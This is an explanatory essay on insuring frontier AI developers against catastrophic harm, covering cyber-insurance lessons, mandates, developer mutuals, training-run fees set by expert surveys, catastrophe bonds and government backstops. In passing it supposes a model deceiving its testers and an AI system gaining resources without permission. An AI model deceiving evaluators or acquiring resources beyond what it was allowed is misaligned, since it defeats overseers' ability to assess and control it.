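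Cyber insurers lacked data because companies didn't have to report most attacks, and because attackers changed their methods as defenses improved. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second check besides a password) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a customer that improved its security saved nothing. Closer inspection might have helped, but it was expensive, and customers could move to a competitor that asked fewer questions.

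Some insurers even made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, the lawyers that insurers provide sometimes keep investigators' findings from being recorded or shared, in case a plaintiff uses them. This can reduce what the customer owes without reducing the chance of another attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI. If a criminal used a model to write malware, for example, the victim and the insurer might never find out that a model was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests.

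Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring some defenses, including multi-factor authentication. He also points out that the business is profitable, with losses of only 32 percent of premiums in 2017 despite the NotPetya attack. Schwarcz and Wolff don't dispute that insurers charged enough overall, which is what that figure shows, but an insurer can make money from careless customers if it charges them enough.

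Trout agrees that hiding evidence is a serious danger, and thinks strict liability would help, because hiding negligence would not protect a developer from liability. A developer could still benefit from hiding evidence that its model caused the harm, so the reporting rules that Schwarcz and Wolff want would also be useful under strict liability.

### When insurance reduces harm

In his 2025 article, Trout tries to explain why insurance succeeds in some industries and fails in others. An insurer can counteract moral hazard by inspecting the company, setting conditions or charging more for risky behavior. Harm falls only if these efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard adds.

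Suppose an uninsured company causes $100 million of expected harm a year, and being insured makes it less careful, which adds $20 million. If the insurer's inspections prevent $50 million, the total falls to $70 million. If the insurer only sends a questionnaire, which prevents $5 million, the total rises to $115 million.

Compulsory insurance could improve safety most where companies would otherwise take too little care, for instance because they could not pay for a disaster or because the harm would fall on strangers instead of customers. The improvement depends on how much effort insurers put into making their customers safer. Insurers inspect more thoroughly when they sell a few large policies than when they sell thousands of small ones. Competition can discourage this effort, because a rival can offer a lower price to a customer the insurer has just made safer.

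Studies of pollution insurance fit this account. Trout reports that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it or reduced it only slightly, while insurance against major spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. But Trout also cites a 2004 study of car insurance, the most familiar compulsory kind, in which Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers.

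### A narrow mandate instead of a broad one

Trout uses this framework to compare two possible laws.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
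| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure and similar threats |
| Insurers allowed | Any, including pure captives | Only financially strong insurers, and no pure captives |

He expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes and learn what the other risks cost only as claims came in. Waiting for claims is a sensible way to learn about chatbot errors, but the first claim for a catastrophe might be ruinous. The largest developers would insure themselves through pure captives, and so avoid outside scrutiny.

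Trout favors the narrow mandate because an insurer that could lose $2 billion on one policy would have to study the danger in advance. Such an insurer would be hard to find. He estimates from conversations with people in the industry that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy's limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover, compared with about 0.2 percent for a reactor site. He expects that insurers would not sell cover much above $500 million.

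Trout doesn't want the mandate to halt AI development, so he suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual. If developers refuse, governments could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool much like ANI. He expects a mutual to charge less, because it would return any surplus to its members, and to invest more in safety.

The narrow mandate is clearly the better of the two, but $2 billion is small compared with the catastrophes that motivate it. Like the $200 billion cap, that limit would give the insurer little reason to make the worst accidents smaller. The richest developers could pay $2 billion themselves, so for them the mandate's value would depend almost entirely on how good the insurer's inspections are.

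### Who should judge whether a developer is safe?

In September 2026, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposed a developers' mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm that Kvist and Dattani co-founded (Konrad, 2025). The company could profit if insurers took on a larger role in governing AI. Trout says he finished the research for his 2025 article before he joined and without the company's funding.

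A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members, who understand the technology better than any outside insurer. Each member would also lose money if another caused an accident. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged its members to build in brick. But those members were protecting their own houses, as nuclear operators protect their own plants. Electric utilities also mostly served separate territories, so they had little to lose by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a safety review might reveal what a rival is about to release.

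Antitrust law could limit the mutual's strongest sanction, which is to exclude a developer. Trout notes that insurers are partly exempt from that law, but not when they take part in boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. If insurance were compulsory, any refusal would keep a competitor out of the market, and the mutual would need good evidence that it refused for safety reasons. An article in Lawfare suggests a different form of self-government, modeled on the organization that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would write binding rules, which the government could approve or change.

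Another approach is to license private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire them. Weil objects that auditors who depend on developers for repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities chose who rated them. By contrast, an insurer that approves a dangerous developer must pay for the resulting harm, up to the policy's limit. Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing company that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was safe. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks this works because their customers want products that won't hurt them. An AI system, however, may harm people who were never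 its customers.

Weil is right that insurers have a better incentive than hired auditors, but cyber insurers had money at stake too, and most still settled for questionnaires. He acknowledges that bearing the risk is not enough, and wants insurers to hold adequate capital and leave customers with part of each loss. A mutual would have less of an advantage over auditors, because the developers it judged would own it. A mutual with six members might be reluctant to impose a standard that would delay all six, even though each would have a financial reason to object if another was reckless.

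## Who could pay for, or put a price on, losses too large to insure?

Private insurers cannot cover a trillion-dollar disaster, and after human extinction nobody could collect a payout. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed that the government insure developers and charge them before they train a dangerous model.

### A fee for each training run

Trout's program would be compulsory for any developer training a model above a certain size. The government would promise to pay for disasters the model caused, and in return the developer would pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations in the run multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms.

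A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the likelihood of each in a survey. If a training run had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, the fee for that risk would be $100 million.

The government once charged nuclear operators for a similar indemnity, but it calculated the fee by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so operators could lower it only by designing a smaller plant. Trout wants a fee that rewards other precautions too. However, his sample survey question is about the danger from any AI trained with a given amount of compute, so a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for models trained with the same amount. He also mentions individualized fees, but to set those, the experts would have to judge each developer's safeguards,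 which few outsiders have seen.

The insurance would be worthless against extinction because, as Trout acknowledges, the government couldn't pay either. But the fee would still work as a tax. Trout describes his program as a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm that an activity imposes on other people.

The developer pays Trout's fee before training, so collecting it doesn't depend on a smaller incident happening first, as Weil's punitive damages do, or on anyone being solvent after the catastrophe. For a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction, the fee would be $80 trillion, the same as the uncollectable award under Weil's scheme. But the developer could not start training until it had reduced the risk enough to afford the fee, which would be $8 billion at a risk of one in 10 million.

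### Paying experts to be honest

Good forecasters usually receive their reward after the outcome shows who was right. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this fails for a global catastrophe, because a reward paid afterwards means little to the experts. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec (2004) introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* to score answers that nobody can check.

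Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the respondents will choose each answer. As Carvalho and Larson (2011) explain in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, the score has two parts. The information score is

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. If 30 percent of respondents give an answer that the group predicted for 20 percent, each of them receives ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the group had predicted 40 percent, they would each receive about −0.29. The prediction score is a penalty for misjudging the other respondents. On a question with two answers, someone who predicted a 20–80 split when the result was 30–70 would lose about 0.03.

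Suppose an engineer has seen a model deceive its testers and thinks a disaster is likely. Her experience is some evidence that others have seen the same thing, so she expects more people to share her view than the group will predict. She can therefore expect a good score for her honest answer, even if she is in the minority. Giving a popular answer she doesn't believe wouldn't help, because the group will have predicted that it is popular.

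But a participant does best by answering honestly only if she expects the others to do the same. Trout would therefore make sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine anyone who colludes, and reward whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from running their own surveys of the experts shortly beforehand.

Developers would have a reason to give low estimates, since these reduce their fees. Trout suggests making the payments for good scores much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. He argues that the second option would give a developer a reason to break any agreement with competitors to understate the risk, because higher estimates would raise the competitors' fees. But it would also give the developer a reason to exaggerate the risk.

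Independent experts might exaggerate too. Lehmann notes that the theory assumes respondents care only about their reward, not how their answers are used. Many people who study AI risk care a great deal about whether developers slow down. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and does not yet recommend any for policy, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. Most are also too complicated for respondents to understand how to earn the reward. Simpler methods may be more promising. In an experiment with 1,284 online participants, people told that they would earn the most by predicting skilled forecasters' answers gave more accurate estimates than people who were simply asked for their estimates.

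Even honest experts can be wrong, and if they share a mistake, the fee will be wrong too. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey of over 2,500 AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event was 5 percent, but a tenth of respondents put it at 25 percent or more. Those estimates were not for a single training run, but if experts disagreed as much about one, a fee based on the highest tenth of estimates would be at least five times the fee based on the median. Surveying experts is the weakest part of Trout's proposal, though a fee based on a poor estimate might still be better than no fee.

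### Returning the money to safety research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their competitors can copy the results. He would allocate the money through quadratic funding, a formula devised by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. Developers donate to the projects they choose, and the government tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations.

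If four developers each give $1 million to a project, the square root of each gift is 1,000. The roots add up to 4,000, whose square is 16 million, so the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million and no one else contributes, the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing. The government's money therefore goes to research that several developers value but none would fund alone.

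A developer could cheat by splitting its $4 million among four apparently separate donors, and a handful of frontier developers could easily agree to support one another's projects. Trout says the scheme would need defenses against both. He expects the projects to need little other vetting, since developers would want research that lowers their fees, but research that merely reassured the survey's experts would also lower them.

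### Making rivals pay

Under Friedman's "shared residual liability", if a developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other developers would cover the excess after the disaster. Each would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, estimated from measures such as compute, model size and AI revenue. If a developer with $100 billion caused $400 billion of harm, the others would owe the remaining $300 billion. One that accounted for 40 percent of their combined riskiness would pay $120 billion, and one that accounted for 10 percent would pay $30 billion.

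Friedman wants to give developers a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. Developers might also form a mutual insurer to cover the new liability. He would add an antitrust exemption so that they could agree on safety practices without fear of prosecution.

Making rivals pay could create moral hazard, because a developer could leave part of the cost of its recklessness to them. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. He adds that victims already bear whatever a developer can't pay, and that rivals are better able than victims to do something about its recklessness.

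Developers may not be able to do much about one another's risks. A developer can't inspect a rival's unreleased models or stop it from training them, and it might owe $30 billion for a decision it knew nothing about. Compute and revenue are crude measures of risk, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. An AI disaster would also probably lower the value of every AI company just when they needed to raise money. Friedman's scheme would still make more money available to victims than bankruptcy does, but only up to what the whole industry could pay.

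### Selling the risk to investors

Investors in catastrophe bonds put up the money in advance, which avoids the risk that they can't pay after a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes these bonds for AI, modeled on those for hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate legal entity holds the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors an annual return. If a defined disaster occurs, some or all of the money goes toward the damage, and the investors lose that amount.

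A catastrophe bond's contract has to define the event that triggers payment. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow faster payment but might not match the actual harm. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, but that would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. A proposal in AI Frontiers would restore some of that incentive by charging developers more if they scored badly on an independent safety index.

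AI Frontiers assumes that bond investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would demand an annual return of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds of about $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. A $5 billion market would cover 0.5 percent of a trillion-dollar loss.

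These bonds would also be harder to sell than hurricane bonds. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but a major AI disaster would probably lower the value of investors' technology shares just as they lost money on the bonds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover, and that someone still has to assess the developer before investors can price the risk. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds, it would suggest that the danger is greater than developers assume. But it might equally mean that investors couldn't judge the danger.

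### Asking taxpayers to stand behind insurers

A government backstop would pay for losses above what private insurance covers. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes one for AI, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to buy private liability insurance, creating an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and having the federal government reinsure the extreme ones.

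CSIS also favors the nuclear model, with roughly $500 million of private cover, an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government covering losses above both. It wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but activate it only when there is better data on AI accidents. It warns that the law must define in advance which events qualify. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of roughly $1.4 billion until they settled in 2024.

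One argument for a backstop is that insurers may withdraw cover after a disaster. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout and colleagues report that airlines and construction projects stopped because they couldn't get the insurance they needed. Congress responded with a federal backstop for terrorism insurance, and insurers returned to the market.

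But Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. The Treasury can recover some of what it pays through surcharges on later commercial policies, but businesses in general pay those surcharges. An AI backstop that charged nothing in advance would have the same defect. Trout and colleagues argue that the government would probably rescue victims or critical industries anyway, so it might as well commit beforehand and require premiums and security measures in return.

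| Design | Who pays for the losses | When they pay | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's indemnity | The government, funded partly by developers' fees | Fees before training, losses afterwards | What the government can pay |
| Shared residual liability | The responsible developer, then its rivals | After the disaster | What the industry can pay |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Before the disaster | The size of the bond, perhaps $500 million at first |
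| CSIS's backstop | Insurers, then the industry, then taxpayers | Mostly after the disaster | Private layers in the tens of billions, then whatever Congress allows |

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion-a-year market in the United States. CSIS replies that if they are right, its proposed backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That overlooks moral hazard, because insurers and developers might be less careful if they expected the government to pay. The growth of cyber insurance also doesn't prove that a market can cover catastrophes, since cyber policies exclude or limit many of them.

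### Can anyone price a disaster that has never happened?

An appendix to Trout's 2025 article reviews how well insurers have priced rare disasters. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and fared fairly well during COVID-19. But insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and courts ruled that some of their policies covered pandemics when the insurers had thought they didn't. Trout also blames the pandemic for the sharp rise in cyber insurers' losses in 2020 and 2021, because criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work. Even the worst-hit insurers of large, complex cyber risks rarely had losses above about 130 percent of their premiums in a year.

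Trout concludes that insurers do well with dangers they have recognized, even when the odds are uncertain, and fail badly with those they have not thought of. This is plausible but relies partly on hindsight. Pandemics were a recognized danger in 2019, and Trout classes them as unforeseen only for the insurers that lost money. The successful insurers had also capped their losses. Adjusted for inflation, the nuclear pool's maximum cover has barely risen since 1957, so its record is evidence that insurers can price the first layer of a catastrophic loss, but not that they can price all of it.

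The Treasury's terrorism program already describes an imaginary attack each year and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to estimate the losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in an essay for AI Frontiers, propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes.

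The exercise would help identify scenarios nobody has considered. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main obstacle to analyzing AI risk is the difficulty of listing the possible catastrophes, because people tend to infer future dangers from past ones. Working through a scenario can also reveal a precaution worth taking, even if the loss estimate is poor.

But pricing the risk also requires an estimate of how likely a disaster is. For a disaster that would cost $240 billion, the expected annual loss is $2.4 billion if the odds are 1 in 100 a year and $24 million if they are 1 in 10,000. Carpenter's exercise would estimate the damage and Trout's survey is meant to estimate the odds, so the two could be combined. The government would also have to ask insurers about uninsured losses. Otherwise, the same disaster would appear to cost less as insurers exclude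 AI from more policies.

### What lawmakers have taken up

American lawmakers have focused on who should be liable and who should check the models, rather than on who could pay. Illinois SB 3444 would shield developers from liability if they publish safety reports. A developer that couldn't be held liable would have no reason to buy liability insurance, and its victims would have no claim for an insurer to pay. The frontier AI law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and obtain outside audits. According to CSIS, the audit results have no legal consequences, so a good result doesn't protect the developer from a lawsuit.

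An Ohio bill, still in committee in early August, would give more weight to outside checks. If a licensed organization had verified an AI system, courts would presume that the developer was not liable for the risks the organization had checked, unless there was clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as deceiving the organization. CSIS supports licensing such organizations in a report sponsored by the nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea.

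The Future of Life Institute's model bill would instead make frontier developers strictly liable, but it would take effect only if a legislature adopted it. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside the companies. The draft had one Republican backer and was not law as of December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under either proposal, victims could still collect no more than the developer and its insurers could pay.

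The Trump administration has preferred to rely on existing liability law, which leaves the same gap. No jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. CSIS describes new AI laws in Illinois, New York and Connecticut but reports no insurance mandate in any of them. China has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier for businesses to get, but their purpose is to speed up AI adoption.
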